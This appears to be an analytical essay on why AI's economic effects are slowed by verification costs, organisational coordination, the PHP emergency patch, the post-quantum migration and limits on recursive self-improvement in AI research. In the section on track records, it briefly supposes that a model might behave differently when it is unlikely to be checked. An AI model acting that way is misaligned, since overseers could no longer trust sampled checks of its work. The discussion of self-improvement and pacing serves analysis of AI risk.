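Surveys suggest that more people use AI than trust it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that about 66 percent used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of programmers, 84 percent used AI tools or planned to, up from 76 percent a year earlier, while the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31 to 46 percent.

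This can be sensible. Suppose an AI's draft is right 80 percent of the time and saves half an hour when it is. If the user can check the draft in five minutes and does the job by hand when it is wrong, the AI saves 19 minutes on average. If the user can't check it and fixing a bad draft takes ten hours, the user loses more than an hour and a half on average. Using the AI makes sense only in the first case, even though the user trusts it equally in both.

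In the Melbourne survey, 66 percent of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 percent said they had made mistakes because of AI. So people who say they have little trust in AI may still use it carelessly.

Distrust probably matters more when people vote than when they choose for themselves. In early 2025 the motoring organization AAA found that 61 percent of American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car and 13 percent would trust one. Waymo was already selling about 200,000 rides a week, because a robotaxi company needs only a small minority of people in each city as customers. But people who distrust the cars also vote, and legislators can keep the cars out for everyone, as in New York.

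### Needing fewer human checks

The methods that worked for proofs can also work for some software. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years. AI that can formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours should greatly reduce the work such proofs require. Someone still has to specify what the program should do, which is easy for a sorting routine but very hard for a hospital's records system. And nobody can write "this drug helps patients" as a formal statement for Lean to check.

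For everything else, the obvious solution is to have AI check AI. How well this works depends on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the author. Suppose an author is wrong 10 percent of the time and a reviewer catches 90 percent of the errors. Then only 1 percent of the results contain an undetected error. But if half of the errors come from a blind spot that both share, the reviewer misses all of those, and 5.5 percent of the results contain an undetected error. Ten more reviewers with the same blind spot could not bring that below 5 percent.

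Different AI models often seem to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. An AI reviewer is therefore most useful when it tests the work instead of only reading and judging it, for example by running the program or trying to carry out the attack a report describes.

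A track record can also replace checking, and random sampling can build one with relatively few checks. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen results and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of all the results are wrong, whether there are 3,000 or 300,000. Anthropic's dashboard shows that 94.2 percent of the reviewed flaws were valid, but the reviewers gave priority to serious findings, so this isn't a random sample. The valid flaws also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Anthropic must have reclassified some older findings too, because the number counted as valid rose by 1,433 between August and November while the firms reviewed only 1,368 more. The 94.2 percent figure would have been a poor guide to what Stenberg received.

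Track records go out of date. AI companies release new models every few months, so by the time a model has a year-long track record, few people still use it. Its replacement is usually better, but may fail on different tasks. Checking only a sample of a model's work also assumes that the model behaves the same whether or not anyone is likely to check.

The remaining option is to act without checking. This is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot and undo, as with a draft email or a trial version of a website. It is riskier when results build on one another. OpenAI's October paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depended on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed at the time. If each unchecked result has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a conclusion that depends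 on 50 of them has about a 40 percent chance of relying on at least one error. Lean removes nearly all of that risk in mathematics, so AI can build on its own theorems as fast as it can formalize them, but biology and economics have no comparable safeguard.

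## Coordination within firms and between them

A company can trust an AI's work completely and still gain little from it if everyone else keeps working as before. An insurer might use AI to assess claims in a minute instead of a day. But if a committee approves payments every second Thursday, customers will get their money about as late as they used to. To pay them sooner, the insurer has to change who approves what, and several departments have to agree to the change. How long that takes depends partly on money but mostly on people's decisions, and it tends to take longer when more people have to decide together.

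### How factories switched to electricity

The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example of this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). New York and London had electric generating stations by the early 1880s. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to a History News Network article summarizing David's paper.

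A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft down to the machines. To use a single lathe, the owner had to turn the whole shaft. Long shafts wasted power, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine and put the machines that used the most power closest to it, even if materials then had to travel back and forth between floors.

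Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces how factories moved from steam to electric power between 1880 and 1930. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy but changed little else. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally they put a motor on every machine. Without the shafts, they could build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Devine found that the energy savings mattered less than the additional output from the same workers and capital.

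Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, about half in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year from 1899 to 1919 and by about 5 percent a year in the 1920s. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. The exception, transportation equipment, had already had a decade of exceptional growth. David estimated that the spread of motors could explain roughly half of the acceleration.

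The delay had several causes. A steam-powered factory that still worked wasn't worth tearing down, electricity was expensive until large power stations spread, and architects and managers had to learn what the new layout made possible. David and Wright argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that technology alone can't explain the productivity surge of the 1920s. Britain's experience was different even though it had the same motors. In the United States, wages had risen sharply as immigration fell, so owners had more reason to reorganize.

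Most of these causes apply less to AI. A business can start using it without a new building, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. Forty years is therefore a poor forecast for AI. But managers still have to work out a better arrangement and give up one that works.

### The dip before the gain

Reorganizing can also make a company look less productive at first. Take a firm whose 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, so output falls to $9 million and measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The ten are producing a better way of working, but statisticians don't count that as output. A year later everyone is back at their normal jobs and the firm produces $11.5 million. Measured productivity rises by 28 percent that year, although it is only 15 percent higher than before the reorganization.

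Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper. They estimated that counting the reorganization, training and other hidden investment that went with computers and software would raise the official level of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by about 16 percent. They inferred the size of this investment largely from companies' stock market values, so the estimate depends on how accurately investors valued those companies.

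The J-curve can be used to excuse a useless tool, because such a tool also produces costs and no gain at first. The difference appears only later, when firms that reorganized around a useful tool should pull ahead. A study of American manufacturers by Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that plants adopting industrial AI lost productivity at first, especially older plants, and that early adopters later grew faster. This gives the theory some support, but the study looked at AI from before ChatGPT, and well-run plants may have adopted earlier, which could also explain their faster growth.

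### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on this kind of history to forecast that AI will transform the economy over decades. Their main argument is that methods improve, products are developed and people adopt them at different speeds, so fast progress in methods is little evidence of how fast adoption will be.

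In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay of the same name, Narayanan used programming to illustrate the stages from invention to adaptation. Language models were the invention, and an AI code editor was a product. He classed people making simple apps for themselves as early adoption. In the last stage, adaptation, people would change their habits around the technology, for example by having nearly all their software made to order. He also warned that tests of a model's ability don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

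A related mistake is to count users without measuring how much they use the product. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but by one estimate the essay cites, it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors can hurt people. Prospect mentions two of their examples: self-driving cars, which kept encountering unusual situations, and hospital software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers at the University of Michigan checked a widely used sepsis model in 2021, they found that it missed two thirds of the patients who developed the condition and raised alerts for 18 percent of everyone admitted. Its developer had reported much better results. Hospitals can find such a gap only by testing the software on their own patients, which takes time no matter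 how good the next model is.

In a follow-up later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that "normal" didn't mean small, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. So they allow that AI could change nearly everything, but deny that it will do so suddenly.

### AI that helps with its own adoption

AI can do some of the work of fitting itself into a company, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. It can connect old databases, write instructions, answer employees' questions and draft the documents for a security review. The essay "The real AI deploys itself" takes this idea furthest. A shortage of people with the skills to install them slowed many earlier technologies, and AI directly adds to the supply of those skills.

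By Amdahl's law, the time saved depends on how much of the delay is work. If a reorganization takes two years, with 16 months of work and eight of waiting for managers to agree, making the work ten times faster cuts the total to under ten months. That would be a big improvement on what any earlier technology achieved. But a manager whose department would shrink has no reason to agree sooner, and a detailed plan from an AI may just make it clearer what to oppose.

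New firms can avoid much of the disagreement over reorganizing because they have no old arrangement to protect. If a newcomer with 1 percent of a market doubled its share every year, it would have 64 percent after six years, even if no established company changed how it worked. Such rapid growth seems plausible in software, advertising or accounting, but less so for hospitals and electric utilities, which need licenses and expensive sites, and whose customers often can't switch.

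oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to the logic of the essay instead. Even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that they will continue as those of earlier technologies did. This is correct, but it only weakens the argument for slowness. Someone who expects a break with the past still has to say what will cause it and when, and the labor argument is the best candidate.

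*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that such disputes depend less on technical facts than on people's beliefs about how technology has changed over history, including what period a prediction should cover and what path progress will follow. That seems true of much of the debate, but the two sides also make different predictions about businesses, some of which can be checked.

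### What businesses have gained so far

Surveys from around the start of 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well. About 18 percent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries and found a much higher figure, about 70 percent. (The Census survey includes many tiny businesses.) Yet the executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average, and more than 80 percent of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

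Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in occupations where chatbots should be useful. They found that chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their time, with no noticeable effect on earnings or recorded hours.

In the United States, GDP grew by a little over 2 percent in 2025, and output per hour by between 2 and 3 percent. That is faster than in the 2010s but no faster than during the computer boom around 2000, so Noah Smith's "decent but not amazing" seems about right. Some of the GDP growth came from building data centers. That construction shows that companies expect AI to be useful, but the growth it adds isn't a gain from using AI.

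However, national productivity figures can miss gains from AI. If AI saves half of all workers 3 percent of their time, and their employers turn half of that into additional output, the economy gets a one-time productivity gain of 0.75 percent. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons. The effect would have to be several times larger to show clearly in the national figures.

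These surveys also mostly describe the chatbots of 2024 and 2025, while the labor argument is about AI that can do a day's work alone. Companies are clearly buying more of that kind of AI, judging by how fast the capacity to run AI agents has grown. Programming at AI companies has already changed, but those companies build the tools, work almost entirely on computers and can test most of the results, so they are about the easiest case. The evidence is against the view that capable AI spreads through the economy by itself within months, but we can't yet tell from it whether the remaining delay is five years or thirty. A stronger sign of a short delay would be ordinary companies reorganizing faster with each generation of models, or new companies taking large shares of old markets.

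### Replacing the internet's encryption

Nobody can order everyone on the internet to change how they protect their data, the way an executive can order a reorganization within a company. When a customer connects to a bank, both computers have to use the same method of encryption, so the bank can't drop an old method until its customers' devices support a new one. The switch also depends on the suppliers of the bank's software, card machines and security certificates.

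Organizations have known for years that they would have to replace most of today's public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers set up a secret connection, because it would fail against a large quantum computer. The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first post-quantum standards in 2024. The US government originally planned to finish its own switch by 2035. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), an executive order in 2026 moved this deadline to 2030, and Google set itself a target of 2029.

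AI then provided a more urgent reason. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American systems to speed up immediately, citing discoveries by AI companies that affected some cryptography in current use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They didn't name any algorithms, but said that the new standards don't share these weaknesses and that there was no immediate threat to the public.

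The reactions collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) show that outsiders could only guess which cryptographic algorithms were affected. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and said he had been briefed, told people to assume that both main families, RSA and elliptic curves, were at risk. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thought that the common elliptic curves were probably vulnerable and that RSA might work as a stopgap.

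The new deadlines for switching to post-quantum cryptography vary a lot with how many parties have to act. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. But Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which seven other large companies also signed, calls for everyone to move "as soon as possible" and gives no date. The companies can't set deadlines for computers they don't run, such as a small hospital's.

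Much of the work is finding out what to replace. The NSA's instructions, as listed by Otto, include making an inventory of public-key algorithms, updating the systems that issue certificates, and deciding what to do about equipment that can't take an update. AI should be very good at searching millions of lines of code for old algorithms, but it can't update a sealed controller in a water plant, which someone has to pay to replace. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, still advised most users to take a measured approach. A hurried change could also do harm by locking people out of a bank.

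The length of the migration matters even if nobody can break today's encryption yet. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Nothing can protect the copies they already have. If a file must stay secret for ten years, the old method has to remain safe for 15 years if the owner takes five years to switch, but only 11 if the switch takes one.

One part of the switch to post-quantum cryptography went quickly because a few companies could make the change for their users. Google turned on post-quantum protection for ordinary connections by default in Chrome in 2024, and Cloudflare supported it for the many websites it serves. By late 2025 it covered about half of the traffic from people visiting those sites. Certificates, which prove that a website is genuine, have moved more slowly because browsers, certificate issuers and websites all have to change.

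### Fixing PHP

PHP, the programming language behind around 70 percent of websites, faced a faster-moving emergency in October 2026. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found signs in 2024 that PHP could corrupt its own memory when a request used too much of it. The security team proposed several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking other people's extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw, so work stalled and restarted over many months.

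Rules like this can block almost anything. If each of ten members has a 20 percent chance of objecting to a fix, all ten will accept it only about 11 percent of the time, while a majority will accept it about 97 percent of the time. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure", also blamed a lack of resources, and said the team was moving toward majority decisions.

On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working way to take over a server through the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Calif's team had used AI, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026). The fix immediately became the Foundation's top security priority and was ready 71 days later. AI helped prove that waiting was dangerous, and the people who had been unable to agree on a fix then chose one themselves.

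The plan was to give the largest web hosts the fix before announcing it. But on October 20, at about 15:00 UTC, the identifiers of two critical flaws began to circulate online. The Foundation says this was two days before the planned release, while *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) gives the gap as one day. Some attackers knew about the flaws even earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon saw an attempt to exploit them on October 17.

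PHP released the fixes at 13:40 UTC on October 21, less than 23 hours after the leak. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). WordPress urged site owners to update in *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026), a notice timestamped four minutes after PHP's release. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services offline until it could patch them safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026).

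After that, the pace depended on each website's owner. Many owners spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all and where to get the fix, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Eser Deniz secured more than 300 websites within 24 hours. In *php2shell* (2026), he credits automatic updates and a ready list of which server ran which version. He is promoting the tool that provided both, but the explanation is believable, since an owner without a list has to make one before patching.

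The feared wave of break-ins didn't come. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The lack of attacks can't settle that, because a successful response would have had the same result. Whittaker credits both the early access for large hosts and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. He expects patching to go on for a long time. Haste also had a downside. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that PHP had to patch seven more critical flaws in November, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete.

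### What makes coordination fast

Older cases help separate the causes. In 1963 Sweden's parliament decided to switch the country to driving on the right, and everyone changed sides on the same morning in September 1967 because no driver could sensibly have gone first. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, is nearly the opposite. Engineers published the standard in the 1990s, but each network could wait for the others and keep using workarounds. After almost 30 years, only about half of Google's users connect through it.

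| Change | Who could decide | Shared deadline | Could someone push it to everyone? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on the right in Sweden | Parliament | Yes | Yes, by law | 4 years of planning, then one morning |
| PHP fix, up to its release | A small team | From August 2026, then the leak | Not needed | Stalled since 2024, then 71 days |
| PHP fix, on individual websites | Each owner or host | No | Only at large hosts | Hours to months |
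| Post-quantum protection of web traffic | A few browser makers and hosts | No | Yes | About half of Cloudflare's human traffic in under 2 years |
| The rest of the post-quantum switch | Almost every organization | Only for some | Mostly no | Years |
| IPv6 | Each network | No | No | Unfinished after almost 30 years |

Having one decision-maker seems to matter most, because that person or group can also set the deadline. With many decision-makers, small risks of delay add up. If 20 organizations each have a 95 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all of them are is only 36 percent. A deadline helps when missing it has a consequence, such as browsers refusing to connect to a website. In 2005, researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method for checking that data is genuine, but websites kept using it for years. The last of them switched quickly around 2017, when the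 main browsers stopped accepting it.

When someone can push a default to everyone, most people don't have to decide anything. Better AI probably helps most in these cases, since it can write and test the update, and much of the remaining work is installing it. But this requires someone who already controls the software on other people's machines, as Google does with Chrome. No one has that kind of control over the world's hospitals, and many people would be reluctant to give it to anyone.

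## Compute and human direction in AI research itself

An AI company that wants to use its best model to help build the next one has to coordinate with almost no one else. It doesn't need patient trials or customers' agreement, and it can measure most of the results on its own computers. If gains in machine intelligence quickly lead to faster progress in any field, they should do so in AI research. They would also matter more here than in other industries, because better AI research improves the AI that every other industry uses. A capability takeoff therefore depends largely on what limits AI research.

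AI research is limited mainly by compute for experiments, training time, data, and people's judgment about what to try. Researchers test most ideas by training models with and without them, which uses a lot of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs. A lab with ten times as many ideas and the same chips would soon have a long queue of untested ideas. Training a large model also takes weeks or months, which more chips can shorten only up to a point.

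### When the loop sustains itself

AI now helps to improve AI, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. A model writes code and proposes experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Those algorithms produce a more capable model from the same chips, and that model helps with the next round. The loop doesn't have to accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Benjamin Jones thinks this has happened with computer chips.

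Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep speeding up even if a company added no people or chips. They find that it would if:

**return to research × research gained from better AI × better AI gained from better algorithms > 1**

Each term is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. Progress accelerates only if an improvement in algorithms leads, through better AI and more research, to a proportionally larger improvement. For example, it accelerates if a 10 percent gain eventually brings another 12 percent, but the effect fades if the gain brings only 8 percent.

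Cunningham and colleagues then put rough numbers on the terms. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also tripled. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The loop sustains itself if one more point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

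The best available estimate was that each additional point speeds up AI research by about 9 percent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the Claude model of February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9 percent a point. This is probably too high for research as a whole, because research also depends on compute. If staff productivity accounts for half of research progress, a fourfold gain in productivity only doubles progress, which is between 4 and 5 percent a point.

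The 9 percent figure is an average, though, and the latest points may have added more than the early ones. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff now informally estimate a twelvefold gain. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold would meet the 15 percent threshold if the models gained no more than seven points in between. But neither the fourfold nor the twelvefold estimate is reliable. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

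An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. By Amdahl's law, if AI improves only some of the steps in training, improving them further soon adds little. Some steps also have a ceiling. A program that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of growth. They think AI progress could accelerate on tasks that are easy to check, such as programming, but not on the messier work that makes up most of the economy.

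### More tasks and more copies

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI divides AI progress into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research a chip produces on those tasks. With a fixed number of people and chips, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

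If AI learns to do every research task but becomes no more efficient, a lab whose chips can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers still has only 1,000, spread over more work. A fixed number of researchers can't keep progress accelerating when ideas get harder to find. If instead efficiency grows without limit but AI never learns half of the tasks, research hits a ceiling like those in Jones's model. With the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, research could go at most about six times as fast, or about 370 times as fast if people still had to do only a tenth of the tasks.

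In Tadepalli's model, however, progress itself raises the ceiling because better AI takes over more tasks. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) note the same feature in a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, where growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50 percent of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Under this assumption, and given the distribution of METR's task lengths, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do.

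On these estimates, capability improves at more than three times the necessary rate, while efficiency improves at 1.07 times the necessary rate. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because the data are too poor and come mostly from a period when AI did little of the research.

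The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which may be the most important bottleneck. Tadepalli measures research inputs only by the growth in staff, about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also count compute and assume that inputs triple each year. At that rate, the efficiency figure would fall from 1.07 to about 0.84, and progress would not sustain itself. Whether progress can sustain itself therefore depends a lot on how far researchers can do without more compute.

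### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

The elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute also matters here. The table shows what happens if the two start out equally important and labor grows while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity between labor and compute | Research speed with 10 times the labor | With 100 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 4.6 times | About 35 times | None |
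| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No faster | No faster | 1 |

The highest and lowest rows are close to two estimates from a single dataset. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how four leading AI labs changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024 as relative prices changed. In their simpler model, the elasticity was about 2.6, so labs could easily replace compute with people. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow with the size of the largest models, the estimate fell to roughly zero. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

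The case for the higher figure is that good researchers can save compute by testing ideas on small models, stopping failing runs early, and looking for errors before a run starts. The group-testing example in the section on experiments showed how much careful design can save.

The case for the lower figure is that results from small experiments may not hold for larger models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older types of models with and without particular innovations. They could account for an efficiency gain of about 6,930 times between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes that help more as models get larger. Only a factor of 2.6 didn't depend on scale. If future improvements are similar, a lab with a fixed supply of chips could neither test most of them properly nor benefit much from them. But researchers may have found improvements that suit large models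 because they knew larger models were coming. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have looked for other kinds.

Data could also be a bottleneck. Epoch AI says that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. AI can write practice problems and check the answers in programming or mathematics, but it can't produce records of human trials that nobody has run.

### Progress inside the companies

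Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that AI's time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The trend seems solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

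Horizons are much shorter in the companies' everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report from their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons in real work grew as fast as METR's, they would lag about a year and a half behind. Naam argues that OpenAI's horizon is growing much more slowly, which would lengthen the lag.

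Even if METR's trend carries over fully, it wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself. Longer horizons mean greater capability, which is already the stronger of Tadepalli's two conditions, but they provide little evidence of how fast AI is getting cheaper to run.

The most direct evidence about AI speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI causes about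 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

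Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates how much faster research labor must have become for overall progress to double. Growth in training compute accounts for part of that progress, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. If labor and experimental compute are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, that takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner.

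If the elasticity were 0.5, no amount of labor could make algorithms improve more than twice as fast. Cotra's reading of METR's result is therefore evidence against strong complementarity, provided AI caused most of the acceleration. The evidence would be weaker if Anthropic had also greatly increased its compute for experiments.

### What Google's two statements have in common

Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organizational investment. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

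That last figure doesn't measure how much time people save. If those changes took people as long as before, AI could raise the number of changes by only 14 percent. If steering them took a tenth of the time, the same engineers could handle about eleven times as many.

In late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited it for the faster launch schedule, with four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but didn't claim that the self-improvement loop runs by itself.

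Both statements could be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more help from AI to keep progress steady. AI would then be responsible for much of the recent gain without having raised the rate of progress. Four releases in five weeks don't prove a higher rate either, since the models mostly offer different compromises between speed and depth. The loop may also have strengthened after October.

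Google could settle this by publishing how fast its index has risen since October, along with the growth in its staff and compute. A better test would be to randomly assign some research teams an older model for a few months and compare their results with those of teams using the newest one.

### Deciding what to try

People still make most of the decisions about which research to pursue. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code as of May 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes choosing which problems are worth working on as the remaining gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor. Companies can train a model to program by rewarding it whenever the code works. Training it to choose research directions this way is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether a direction was good.

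Some evidence suggests that AI's judgment is improving. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions in real research projects with those of its researchers, the 2025 models did better about half the time. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, as Cunningham and colleagues report. But these decisions came after someone had chosen the project. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result also weakens Tadepalli's assumption that AI can do any task that is short enough, since choosing a research direction may take only an hour and still be beyond it.

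Judgment and compute can partly replace each other. If one experiment in twenty leads to an improvement, and better choices of experiment raise that to one in ten, the same chips yield twice as many improvements. AI with good research judgment would therefore ease the shortages of both chips and experienced researchers. If AI lacks that judgment, a lab can still use it as cheap labor to try many more ideas, but only if the lab has the chips to test them.

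### Waiting on purpose

Some people inside the AI companies want to add a bottleneck to AI research. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in September he called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

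The wait would delay research only slightly while AI contributes little to it, because researchers could keep using the older model. A company that waits 90 days loses about 15 days of progress if the new model makes research 20 percent faster, and 45 days if it makes research twice as fast. The rule would thus slow companies most when the loop was strongest, which is when extra time to look for dangers would be most useful.

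*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. The worry seems fair for costly assessments, which the largest companies can most easily afford. It applies less to the wait, since the companies with the strongest models would lose the most time. A more serious problem is that developers in countries without such a law could use the time to catch up.

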